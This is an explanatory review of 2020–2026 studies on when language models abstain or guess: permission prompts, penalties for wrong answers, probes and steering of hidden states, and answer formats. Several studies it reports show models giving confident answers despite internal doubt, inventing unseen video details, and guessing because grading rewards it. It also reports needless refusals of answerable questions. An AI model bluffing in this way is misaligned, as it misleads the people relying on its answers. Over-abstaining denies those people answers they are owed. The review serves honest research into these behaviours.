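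These results from GPT-3 in 2020 are poor evidence about today's chatbots, because GPT-3 only continued text, whereas developers train chatbots further on how to respond to users. Anthropic's current guide for developers still gives the same advice, listing permission to say "I don't know" first among its basic techniques, but it gives no measurements of how many fewer correct answers a model gives as a result.

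### Pairs of videos with and without the answer

Much stronger evidence comes from TRAPSBench, the physics test that Pramono and colleagues published in August 2026. Of its 1,404 pairs, 202 hide the outcome in one of the two videos and 500 cut one video short. The other 702 use the same intact video twice and change the question, so that one asks for something like the weight of the color red. A model that had only become more cautious would abstain on both items in a pair.

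The silent prompt describes the model as a robot's physical reasoning module and asks for a brief analysis followed by a final answer. The guided prompt adds one sentence telling the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. Three other models then voted on whether each reply abstained. The table gives results for six of the 16 models, with the silent prompt before the arrow and the guided prompt after it. The averages cover 1,354 pairs and exclude 50 others that the researchers restored too late to measure.

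| Model | Accuracy on answerable tests | Correct abstention | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% → 72% | 30% → 83% | 1.5% → 4.2% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 72% → 71% | 18% → 64% | 0.7% → 1.7% |
| GPT-5, reasoning off | 64% → 63% | 12% → 66% | 0.2% → 1.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 54% → 52% | 28% → 39% | 1.1% → 8.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 47% → 46% | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 35% → 33% | 35% → 46% | 9.6% → 12.7% |

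The first three rows are the best behavioral evidence that models can tell when to abstain. The added sentence doesn't indicate which videos lack the answer, so a model can follow it selectively only if it can tell those videos from the rest. With the sentence added, GPT-5 Pro's abstention rate rose by 46 percentage points on unanswerable tests and by only one point on answerable ones. GPT-5 Pro had no examples to copy, unlike GPT-3 in Sabeti's test.

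The same rows are weaker evidence that models need only permission to abstain, because the guided prompt also urges them to do so. The silent prompt puts mild pressure on the model to answer. It stresses that accuracy and efficiency are both critical and tells the model to provide a final answer, which makes "I don't know" look like a failure to do the job. The experiment therefore compares mild pressure to answer with an order not to guess. Pramono and colleagues didn't test a sentence that allowed abstention without urging it, which might have had a smaller effect.

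Although Gemma's false abstention rose steeply, its accuracy fell by only one point. One explanation is that most of the extra abstentions replaced answers that would have been wrong. Another is that the judges could credit a reply for mentioning the right answer even if it then declined to commit to it. The one-point drop could therefore understate how many right answers Gemma stopped committing to.

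False abstention also matters more outside a benchmark, where unanswerable questions are rarer. If a robot's cameras failed to show the answer to 20 questions out of 1,000, then at the rates in the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the guided prompt would abstain on about 17 of the 20 and about 41 of the other 980. Gemma would abstain on about 15 of the 20 and about 250 of the rest. Some of the abstentions on answerable questions would be sensible, since even Gemini 3.1 Pro gets more than a quarter of the answerable tests wrong. But with Gemma, the one sentence of guidance would also stop justified answers.

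The instruction helped much less on some scenes than on others. In one test from the benchmark's original version, two balls enter a tunnel and the question is which comes out first. On average, the models correctly abstained 41% of the time with the silent prompt and 81% with the guided one. When the question was whether a block would slide off a surface, the average was zero with the silent prompt and about 4% with the guided one. The simplest explanation is that the models could tell that the tunnel hid the answer but could not tell that the block video showed too little to settle the question, so permission to abstain made little difference there.

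Defenders of the view could reply that a better prompt might have worked on the sliding block. Sabeti argued in 2020 that a good prompt can prove GPT-3 is able to do something, but a failed one can't prove it is unable, because another prompt might succeed. This is a fair warning against concluding too much from one bad result, but it also makes the view hard to refute, since defenders can blame any failure to abstain on the wording. The view is only testable if they choose the wording before they see the results and keep it fixed across questions.

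### Doubts and inventions in the models' own words

Some models write out their reasoning before the final answer, which offers another way to check whether they detected the problem. Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 unjustified answers from each of six models. For the three models with reasoning traces, 17% to 24% of the traces included doubts about the visual evidence, but the final answers omitted those doubts. Qwen3-VL Think had the highest rate of doubt, yet on several of the datasets it abstained less than a version of the model that doesn't reason first.

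The same gap appears in text. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) trained reasoning models on questions missing a necessary detail. After ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, Qwen3-Thinking detected the missing information in 77.8% of cases but abstained in 63.6%. For a version of DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 64.7% and 52.7%. So in about one case in eight, these models recognized that a question was incomplete but answered it anyway.

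These cases fit the view well, but they are a minority of the failures on video. In each of the six models that Pramono and colleagues examined, 87% to 99% of the unjustified answers described something the video did not show. In one test, an object's movement was completely hidden, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the object came in from the right after one second, hit the left wall at 3.2 seconds and bounced back. A reply like that doesn't suggest that the model had detected the missing evidence and only needed permission to mention it. The model may have invented the details to justify an answer it was going to give anyway, but we can't tell from the text alone.

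### Caution that disappears when a manager wants advice

The video models might have missed something in the pictures. A study of business advice avoids that problem by presenting the same short text in two ways. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) wrote six scenarios in which a company's results improved alongside its use of AI, but the evidence could not show that AI was the cause. In one, writing reports took 40% less time after a firm adopted AI, but the firm had improved its workflow at the same time. The right response is to withhold judgment about the cause, a kind of abstention that Okumura calls causal caution.

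Okumura used the academic prompt to ask for a logical examination of the data "from the perspective of causal relationships", and the practical prompt to ask what management should do, in a form suitable for a meeting. Neither prompt mentioned abstaining. Okumura gave each scenario to four models ten times with each prompt, for 480 responses in total, and counted a response as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as another change at the firm.

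| Model | Cautious, academic prompt | Cautious, practical prompt | Cautious after a request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which Okumura ran the practical prompts again and followed each response with one sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." Depending on the model, between 71% and 100% of the responses that had lacked caution now showed it. The follow-up didn't mention any particular flaw in the evidence, so the models had to find the flaws themselves. They could do this, but the practical request alone hadn't prompted them to.

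The wording of the request mattered a great deal. Of the 35 cautious responses to practical prompts, 34 came from the scenario that asked "How should we judge this?" The other five scenarios took a course of action for granted, for example by asking how to explain it effectively, and only one of their 200 responses was cautious. This is close to the survey researchers' point that a question implies an answer exists. A request for help with a proposal implies that the proposal is sound, and the models mostly responded as if it were.

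Okumura's follow-up does more than give permission, however. It names causality, which the response had neglected, and asking the model to reconsider suggests that its first answer was wrong. A neutral sentence allowing the model to say that the evidence is inconclusive would have been a better test. The study also has no scenarios in which the evidence did justify a causal claim, a problem similar to reporting correct abstention without false abstention. Without such scenarios, we can't tell whether the academic prompt and the follow-up brought out good judgment or a habit of listing objections to any data.

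All six of the experiment's scenarios concern AI at work, all the prompts were in Japanese, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the responses, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of the grades by hand and agreed with 90% of them. Grading errors at that rate couldn't produce gaps of more than 80 points, so the effect of context holds for these scenarios. We don't know whether it would be as large in medicine or finance.

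### Signals inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can look for evidence that its processing distinguishes unanswerable questions before it replies. As the model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score. Researchers set the weights using examples labeled answerable or unanswerable, then check whether the scores separate the two kinds in new examples.

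Probes are usually evaluated by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen unanswerable example a higher score than a randomly chosen answerable one. It is 0.5 for a probe no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. An AUROC of 0.91 means the unanswerable example gets the higher score in 91% of such pairs.

Pramono and colleagues' probes scored a perfect 1 when trained and tested on the same kind of video, but they might only have detected a visible difference between the videos, such as the presence of a wall. The researchers therefore trained each probe on one kind of problem, such as hidden outcomes, and tested it on another, such as impossible questions. For Qwen3-VL 8B, scores on these harder tests ranged from 0.57 to 0.91. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the best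 of the model's 37 layers for each test. But they fell only slightly on average when the unanswerable examples were all ones that the model had answered, so information about answerability was present in the model even when its reply didn't reflect it.

He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, found a similar pattern with ordinary photographs. They removed questions whose wording revealed whether the photograph could answer them, then tested eight open models and three closed ones. When the models simply answered, the open models abstained on 11% of the unanswerable questions and the closed models on 16%. When asked instead to judge whether each question was answerable, the open models correctly rejected 78% of the unanswerable questions and the closed models 95%, but they also rejected 23% and 32% of the answerable ones, respectively. Their judgment was far better than their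 unprompted abstention suggested, but acting on it would have made them abstain on many answerable questions.

Asking for a judgment might itself have created the information about answerability, so He and Chen compared the hidden states of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, when it was judging whether questions were answerable and when it was only answering them. They found a direction in the hidden states that separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.92 when the model was judging. The same direction separated them with an AUROC of 0.90 when the model was only answering. This supports the view, because the model computed nearly as much about answerability when nobody had asked about it.

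A probe can, however, find information that a model never uses, because it is trained only to predict labels supplied by researchers from the model's internal activations. To find out whether a signal affects the model's replies, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the replies change.

Pramono and colleagues did this by steering, which means changing the model's hidden states while it produces a reply. They took the average hidden state for unanswerable videos, subtracted the average for answerable ones, and added the difference at one layer as the model responded to other videos. In Qwen3-VL 8B with the guided prompt, adding the difference raised abstention on answerable videos from 11% to 54%, and subtracting it lowered abstention on unanswerable videos from 67% to 32%. The signal can therefore affect whether the model abstains.

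With the silent prompt, the same steering barely affected abstention, which rose from zero to 1%. Pramono and colleagues describe the prompt as a gate that determines whether the signal, which is present either way, reaches the reply. This is the most literal evidence for the idea that models wait to be told, but it doesn't hold for all models. Steering LLaVA raised false abstention to 50% with either prompt, so that model had no gate. In Gemma the gate was partial, and steering raised the rate from 3% to 17% under the silent prompt and from 25% to 39% under the guided one.

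It is also unclear what the added numbers represent. They made the models decline questions whose answers were in plain view, so they might encode a general tendency to hedge rather than a recognition that evidence is missing. Numbers taken from videos with hidden outcomes worked well on other kinds of problem, but those taken from videos that stop too early had little effect on them, so Qwen3-VL 8B doesn't seem to have a single signal for "I can't tell". Pramono and colleagues showed through steering that such a signal is enough to cause abstention, but they did not establish that ordinary abstention depends on it. Experiments on whether models act on their own confidence address that question more directly.

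Studies of text models suggest that abstention is less all-or-nothing than a gate. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten models just before the first word of each reply. They compared each model's scores for the most likely word to begin an answer and the most likely word to begin an abstention. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but still favored answering for 27% of the unanswerable ones. Parts of the model in earlier layers tended to favor answering, and later parts favored abstaining too weakly to reverse this. Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge. On their account, answering and abstaining compete, and permission might work by shifting the balance slightly toward abstaining, which would also explain why it produces some false abstentions.

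If permission adds only a little weight toward abstaining, its effect should depend on how closely balanced answering and abstaining already were, which could vary with the model, the question and the wording. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) notes that detecting unanswerable questions through prompts has given unstable results across models and datasets. Its method uses the model's hidden states instead.

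The internal evidence for the view also comes largely from different models than the behavioral evidence. Qwen3-VL 8B has the clearest gate, but it gained much less from the guided prompt than the leading models did. Its correct abstention rose by 11 points and its false abstention by 8, so a combined score for accuracy and selective abstention hardly changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Pro showed large and selective gains with the same sentence, but their developers don't publish the weights, so outside researchers can't probe or steer them. Nobody has yet shown both a complete gate and a large, selective response to permission in the same model.

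## The view that models guess because guessing is rewarded

If models can often detect that they lack an answer, they must have learned to give one anyway. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lowers it. Students guess in exams for the same reason, but they also learn outside school that bluffing has bad consequences, whereas developers judge models mainly by exams.

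This explanation is compatible with the view that models wait to be told they may abstain, and might explain why they would. A model could detect that it lacks the answer and still guess because its training rewarded guessing. The explanation also implies that a sentence like "If you don't know, say so" signals to the model that the usual grading doesn't apply. If so, stating a numerical penalty for mistakes should have a similar effect.

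### Where the guesses come from

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. It can pick up spelling from patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can learn only the ones it has read. For an idealized set of such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model can be expected to invent at least about a fifth of the birthdays it is asked for.

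The number of facts that appear only once in the training text can be used to estimate how many are missing from it. This method goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. The proof holds even if the training text contains no errors and many examples of "I don't know".

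However, this argument applies only to pretrained models that match the statistics of their training text. A program that used a list of memorized answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never invent a birthday. Developers could in principle move a chatbot toward that behavior in post-training, the later stage in which they shape how it responds to users. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing survives post-training because of how models are scored.

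### Why guessing wins under right-or-wrong grading

If a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention, guessing raises a model's expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A model that guessed the birthdays of 3,650 strangers would score about 10 points and produce about 3,640 false dates, while one that always abstained would score zero.

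The formal version of the argument assumes that every question has an answer that would earn the point. This holds for a question about someone's birthday, but not for one about an outcome hidden behind a wall in a video. If no answer can earn the point, guessing and abstaining score the same. A model might still guess on unanswerable questions because training on answerable ones made answering a habit, but the scoring argument doesn't establish how far that habit generalizes.

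In April 2026 the same researchers published a revised version of their argument, with new experiments, in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without any instruction about guessing and then with a statement that errors carried no penalty.

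| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, silent prompt | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, silent prompt | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no penalty stated for errors | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, no penalty stated for errors | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With the silent prompt, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. In the last two rows, the prompt included a statement that errors carried no penalty. GPT-5-mini then answered nearly everything and overtook o4-mini. Its right answers rose by about 6 points and its wrong answers by about 56, so only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, compared with 43% of its answers under the silent prompt. GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained where its guesses would have been wrong, which does not raise accuracy.

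### How leading benchmarks treat abstention

To find out how common this grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in June 2025.

| Benchmark | How it grades a reply | Credit for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| BBH | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (hardest level), Omni-MATH | Equivalence to the reference answer | None |
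| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple choice or equivalence | None |
| IFEval | Automatic check that the reply followed instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | Whether a software fix passes tests | None |
| WildBench | Marks out of 10 from a language model | Partial |

Even WildBench may favor guessing. Its guidelines give a score of 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations. Several of the other benchmarks use language models for some of their grading, and these models sometimes accept wrong answers, which slightly increases the reward for guessing further.

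The sample covers only the most prominent tests. One of the leaderboards comes from HELM, a much larger collection that also includes a test of social bias where "unknown" is often the right answer. Anthropic has since reported a "net score" for Claude Opus 4.6 that subtracts a point for each error.

A more serious limitation is that the table describes published tests, not the rewards developers use in training. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scores guide the choice of data, architectures and algorithms, so guessing can spread even if nobody trains a model on the benchmarks themselves. In a summary for OpenAI, they accept that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but say most evaluations encourage guessing.

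The *Nature* paper illustrates how this could happen. The researchers had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice, and replaced the answer with an abstention if the model judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors but lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points. For GPT-5, accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while the average score per question, with one point subtracted for each error, rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the technique. The experiment doesn't show how often developers have made that choice.

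### The penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Subtracting points for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, answering earns on average:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

Abstaining still earns zero, so answering is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*. To discourage answers whose chance of being right is below some target *t*, the examiner needs the two sides to balance exactly when *p* equals *t*. That requires *t* = (1 − *t*) × *L*, which gives:

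*L* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5, 3 for a target of 0.75 and 9 for a target of 0.9. The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which must be a mistake, because a penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile when the chance of being right is above two-thirds, not three-quarters. The *Nature* version uses 3.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
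|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The table gives the average score from answering. A model with a 60% chance of being right should answer if a wrong answer loses 1 point, but abstain if it loses 3.

An examiner can create the same incentives by rewarding abstention instead of penalizing wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, the same rule as before.

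Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt. Their suggested instruction begins "Answer only if you are > *t* confident" and then gives the penalty as the reason. A model could follow the stated threshold without using the penalty, so tests that use this wording can't show whether the model works out for itself when a guess is worth the risk.

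### Behavioral calibration

A model is behaviorally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right is above the stated target and abstains when that chance is below the target. The 2025 paper's definition accidentally reverses this, but its scoring rule makes the meaning clear. The model doesn't have to state a probability, and the same policy earns the best possible score at every target.

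An auditor can test this by asking the same questions with several targets. Suppose a model answers 70 out of 100 questions when the target is 50%, 50 of those at 75%, and 30 of those at 90%. The 20 questions it drops when the target rises to 75% should be ones it had a 50% to 75% chance of getting right, so 10 to 15 of its earlier answers to them should be right. Of the 20 it drops at 90%, 15 to 18 should have been right. At least 27 of the 30 answers it still gives should be right. Demanding a best guess on the 30 questions it always declined would show whether it gets most of them wrong.

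Checking only the accuracy of the answers at each target would be less informative. A model could answer 40 questions it was certain about, guess on 10 it knew nothing about, and still be right 80% of the time, above a target of 75%. Comparing the same questions across targets would expose the ten guesses, because a calibrated model would have abstained on those questions.

Asking models to state their confidence has a different weakness. Humanity's Last Exam reports how far models' stated confidence is from their accuracy. A model that answered every question wrong with 0% confidence would score perfectly on that measure, but it would fail an audit of behavioral calibration because it should have abstained.

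### What the view predicts about permission

If permission to abstain works by telling the model which scoring rule applies, stating a penalty for wrong answers should raise abstention about as much, since it conveys the same information more precisely. Abstention should also rise with the size of the penalty. On each question, the model should switch from answering to abstaining at one particular penalty. That penalty should vary with the question's difficulty, so across a mix of easy and hard questions the abstention rate should rise fairly smoothly.

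Conversely, the view predicts that a model will guess more when told that errors carry no penalty. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate fell by more than 60 percentage points when it was told this.

### Does a stated penalty work as well as permission?

*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, published in October 2026, comes closest to a direct comparison. The researchers took 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options each and removed the right option from each question. The models could choose one of the remaining nine or reply "ABSTAIN". The scoring rule gave 4 points for a right answer, which was never available, and deducted 1 for a wrong answer.

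The researchers varied what followed this scoring rule. In one version, they told the model that it could abstain and should maximize its expected score. In a second, they told it to abstain if unsure, and in a third, to abstain if none of the choices was correct. The table shows how often each model abstained on questions it had answered correctly in all three attempts when the right option was present.

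| Model | Maximize your score | Abstain if unsure | Abstain if no choice is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 77% | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 52% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 24% | 35% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 69% | 68% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78% | 77% | 86% |

For four of the six models, the first two columns differ by less than 3 points, which fits the prediction. But every version included the penalty and named "ABSTAIN" as a possible reply. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* therefore compares two kinds of permission, each combined with a penalty. It has no condition with permission alone, so it can't show that a penalty is an adequate substitute. It also doesn't measure false abstention, because the models had no option to abstain when the right answer was present.

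The third instruction worked best for every model. Incentives do not easily explain this, since the scoring was the same throughout. But only the third instruction included the fact that the list might not contain a right answer. A test-taker who assumes that one option is right has a reason to pick the nearest one.

Some of GPT-5-mini's replies follow this pattern even with the third instruction. It correctly calculated the sum of a series as 1.58198, saw that this wasn't listed, and chose 1.618 as the closest option. On another question it worked out that the answer was 3, saw that 3 was missing, and decided that "the intended answer must be 6", which is the answer to a related problem. An experienced exam candidate who suspected a misprint might do the same. Under this scoring rule, answering 6 would be a good bet if there were more than a 20% chance that the examiner had meant the other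 problem.

An earlier study, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (April 2026), used a much harsher penalty. It gave models university-level science and engineering questions with images. The researchers made about half of the questions unanswerable, for example by masking part of the image or rewriting the question to ask for information it didn't contain. The standard prompt allowed models to abstain but didn't press them to. The "extreme" version added the clause about prison and fines.

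| Model | Correct abstention, standard → extreme | Accuracy on answerable questions, standard → extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% → 42% | 61% → 60% |
| GPT-5 | 5% → 37% | 68% → 62% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL 32B | 4% → 18% | 50% → 47% |

The threat of consequences clearly increased abstention, and Claude gave almost as many right answers as without it. The clause doesn't specify how heavily to weigh a wrong answer against a right one, so it doesn't imply any particular confidence target. It should at least imply a high one, since someone might go to prison. Yet only about two in five of the answers that Claude and GPT-5 still gave were right.

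The same study found that abstention could rise without any threat. When the researchers kept the standard clause but asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, GPT-5's correct abstention rose from 5% to 39%, slightly higher than under the extreme clause. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell to 63%, much as it had under that clause. Claude's correct abstention rose to 27%. Asking for a confidence rating doesn't change the penalty for an error. It may hint that uncertainty is acceptable, or it may make the model's uncertainty more relevant to its reply. If the second explanation is right, models can start abstaining without learning a new scoring rule.

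### Does abstention rise with the penalty?

The mathematics study also raised the penalty for an error from half a point to 1 and then to 2, while keeping the instruction to abstain if no choice was correct. This made almost no difference. On the questions that the models had reliably solved, no model's abstention rate varied by more than 1.5 percentage points.

This result is only weak evidence against the prediction. Because a right answer was worth 4 points, a penalty of *L* makes answering worthwhile when the chance of being right exceeds *L* / (4 + *L*). The three penalties correspond to confidence targets of only 11%, 20% and 33%. A model that had solved the problem and seen that its answer was missing should have abstained at all three. The instruction had also already told the models what to do in that case, so the penalty could add little.

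*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* offers a better test because it uses targets of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how each SimpleQA question would be scored, describing the scoring as a reward for abstaining. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the target rose.

Stating the scoring rule in the prompt also improved the models' scores. With a one-point penalty for each error, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 per question when the prompt didn't mention scoring and 0.18 when it did. Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22, Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.07 to 0.14, and Gemini 3 Pro from 0.43 to 0.46.

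However, the models abstained far too rarely at the higher targets. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, even though it should have answered only when it had a better than 75% chance of being right. At a penalty of 9, fewer than 90% were right.

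These failures could mean that the models overestimated their chances of being right, or that they estimated those chances well and answered anyway. The method of asking twice gives some support to the second explanation. Abstaining when the two answers disagreed improved all four models' scores, even when the prompt already described the scoring. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average rose from 0.18 to 0.30. The models could recognize this sign of uncertainty when they compared their answers, but the scoring rule alone hadn't led them to use it. Still, a model that answers only once hasn't seen the disagreement, so it may have had less information to act on.

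Other results fit the prediction less well. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* cites RiskEval, a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, as finding that models often fail to abstain even when high penalties make abstaining the better choice. The small open models that Moon tested barely changed their behavior when the stated target rose from 50% to 90%. Some leading models do seem to abstain more as the stakes rise, but not in proportion.

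### A habit of answering or a calculation about rewards

The scoring argument shows that guessing is the best policy for a test-taker who wants points, but not that a model represents the points or tries to earn them. Training that rewards right answers and gives nothing for "I don't know" will make a model abstain less, even if nothing in the model corresponds to a score. The model may just have acquired a habit of answering. Permission to abstain might then work only because its wording is familiar, without indicating a different scoring rule.

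If a model calculates whether a guess is worth the risk of a penalty, a developer can choose a penalty that fits the situation, such as a higher one for drug doses than for film trivia, and expect the model to adjust. If the model instead responds to familiar phrases, the size of the penalty may matter much less than the words around it.

The existing experiments don't settle this. Kalai and colleagues found in a small check that describing the scoring as a penalty for errors seemed to work about as well as describing it as a reward for abstaining, which suggests that the models weren't reacting only to threatening words. But besides describing the scoring, the sample wording in their paper tells the model to abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be correct. For a test without penalties, it tells the model to make its best guess. GPT-5-mini could therefore have started answering because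 it was told to.

The view also does not easily explain why GPT-5-mini abstained so often. OpenAI released both GPT-5-mini and o4-mini in 2025, when the popular benchmarks gave almost no credit for abstaining. Yet without any encouragement to abstain, GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions and o4-mini declined 3%. The difference must come from something other than public leaderboards, such as rewards for abstaining during training.

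A scoring rule that penalizes abstaining more than errors would be a cleaner test of whether models calculate their expected score. For example, a prompt could take away half a point for an error and a whole point for abstaining, without adding any advice. A model that calculated its expected score would answer every question, while one that had learned to associate penalties with caution would abstain more.

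## The view that abstention follows the format of the question

If models react to familiar wording instead of calculating rewards, their abstention rates may depend mainly on how a question is laid out. On this view, a model picks an offered "Unknown" in some layouts and not in others, largely regardless of what it knows, so the abstention rate reflects the prompt more than the model.

The view predicts that some formats will make models abstain on questions they can answer, and that others will make them guess when every listed answer is wrong. Researchers have found the first mistake in logic puzzles and the second in medical exams, though both findings have other possible explanations.

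### Adding "Unknown" to true-or-false questions

The main evidence that models abstain too much comes from Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They call the effect "abstention inflation" and describe ten experiments, most of them on three low-cost commercial models. Each question consisted of some facts and a conclusion to assess. Half of the questions came from FLD, a computer-generated set with proofs of up to 20 steps, and half from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary English. In the main experiments, the facts always proved the conclusion either true or false.

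The models first chose between "True" and "False". The researchers then added "Unknown" as a third option ("Uncertain" for FOLIO).

| Questions | Model | Right, two options | Right, third option added | Chose the third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78% | 53% | 42% |
| FLD | GPT-5.4-nano | 62% | 23% | 69% |
| FLD | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77% | 54% | 39% |
| FOLIO | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87% | 75% | 19% |
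| FOLIO | GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 72% | 22% |
| FOLIO | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 88% | 79% | 15% |

On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points and the models abstained on 34.5% of the questions. Adding "Unknown" to exam questions with four options lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average, and no model chose "Unknown" for more than 7.4% of the questions in any set.

Several other experiments rule out superficial explanations. Relabeling the three options as A, B and C changed abstention by at most 6.3 points, so lettered options don't explain why the exam questions were immune. Moving "Unknown" within the list changed it by at most 4.1 points, and making the models' output more random raised it by up to 7.4 points. The abstentions were also mostly consistent. When the researchers repeated the questions that had produced an abstention, the models chose "Unknown" all three times on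 66% of them.

One experiment replaced the word "Unknown" with other words. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" worked equally well. "Triangular" and "Cerulean" worked almost as well, with abstention never differing from the original rate by more than 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would "go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that the presence of an extra option triggers abstention, whatever the option says.

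That conclusion is too strong, because the researchers also changed the instruction. With two options, the FLD prompt asked whether the conclusion was logically true or false. With three, it asked whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined", and this phrase stayed in the prompt when the third option was "Cerulean". A model could therefore work out by elimination that "Cerulean" meant "undetermined". The experiment shows that models can infer what an odd label means, but it doesn't show that the label's meaning is irrelevant.

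### An extra option can change the question

FLD and FOLIO also contain questions whose correct label is "Unknown", because the facts neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. "Unknown" is therefore an ordinary answer to a three-way question, and it describes the facts rather than the model's knowledge. A model that picks it for a provable conclusion has made a logical mistake, which isn't quite the same as declining to answer.

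The two-option version is also easier, since it guarantees that the facts determine the answer. A model that looks for a proof and finds none has some reason to choose "False" if the only other option is "True". If the conclusion may also be undetermined, the failed search is evidence for that too. Long proofs are easier to miss, which would help explain why abstention rose with the number of steps. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models' abstention rates sometimes exceeded 20% even for proofs of one to three steps.

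In one of Ling and colleagues' own examples, two of the premises are that all wage earners are human and that Jack is either a human or a phone. The conclusion is that Jack is a thing and an iPhone, which FOLIO labels false. GPT-5.4-nano answered "False" when it had two options and "Uncertain" when it had three, reasoning that nothing in the premises forces Jack to be an iPhone. The researchers interpret this as the model reaching the right answer and then failing to give it. But showing that a conclusion needn't be true doesn't show that it is false. If "either a human or a phone" allows Jack to be both, "Uncertain" is correct. With two options, the model could answer "False" without deciding whether Jack could be both.

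The exam questions avoid this complication because each had a right answer among the four choices. The instruction also stayed the same when the researchers added "Unknown", so a model could choose it only to express ignorance. The models rarely did, even when they didn't know the answer. GPT-5.4-nano got 51% right on LogiQA, a set of logic questions from Chinese civil-service exams, but chose "Unknown" on only 5.6%. On FLD it got more right, 62%, but chose "Unknown" on 69%.

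Difficulty can't explain that difference. It probably arose because the two prompts asked for different things, which supports a modest form of the view, in which the format strongly affects how often models abstain. It doesn't support the claim that models pick an extra option regardless of what it means. The three models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time on 600 questions where it was the correct label, compared with 34.5% on the other questions. The two rates would have been equal if the models had been reacting only to the format.

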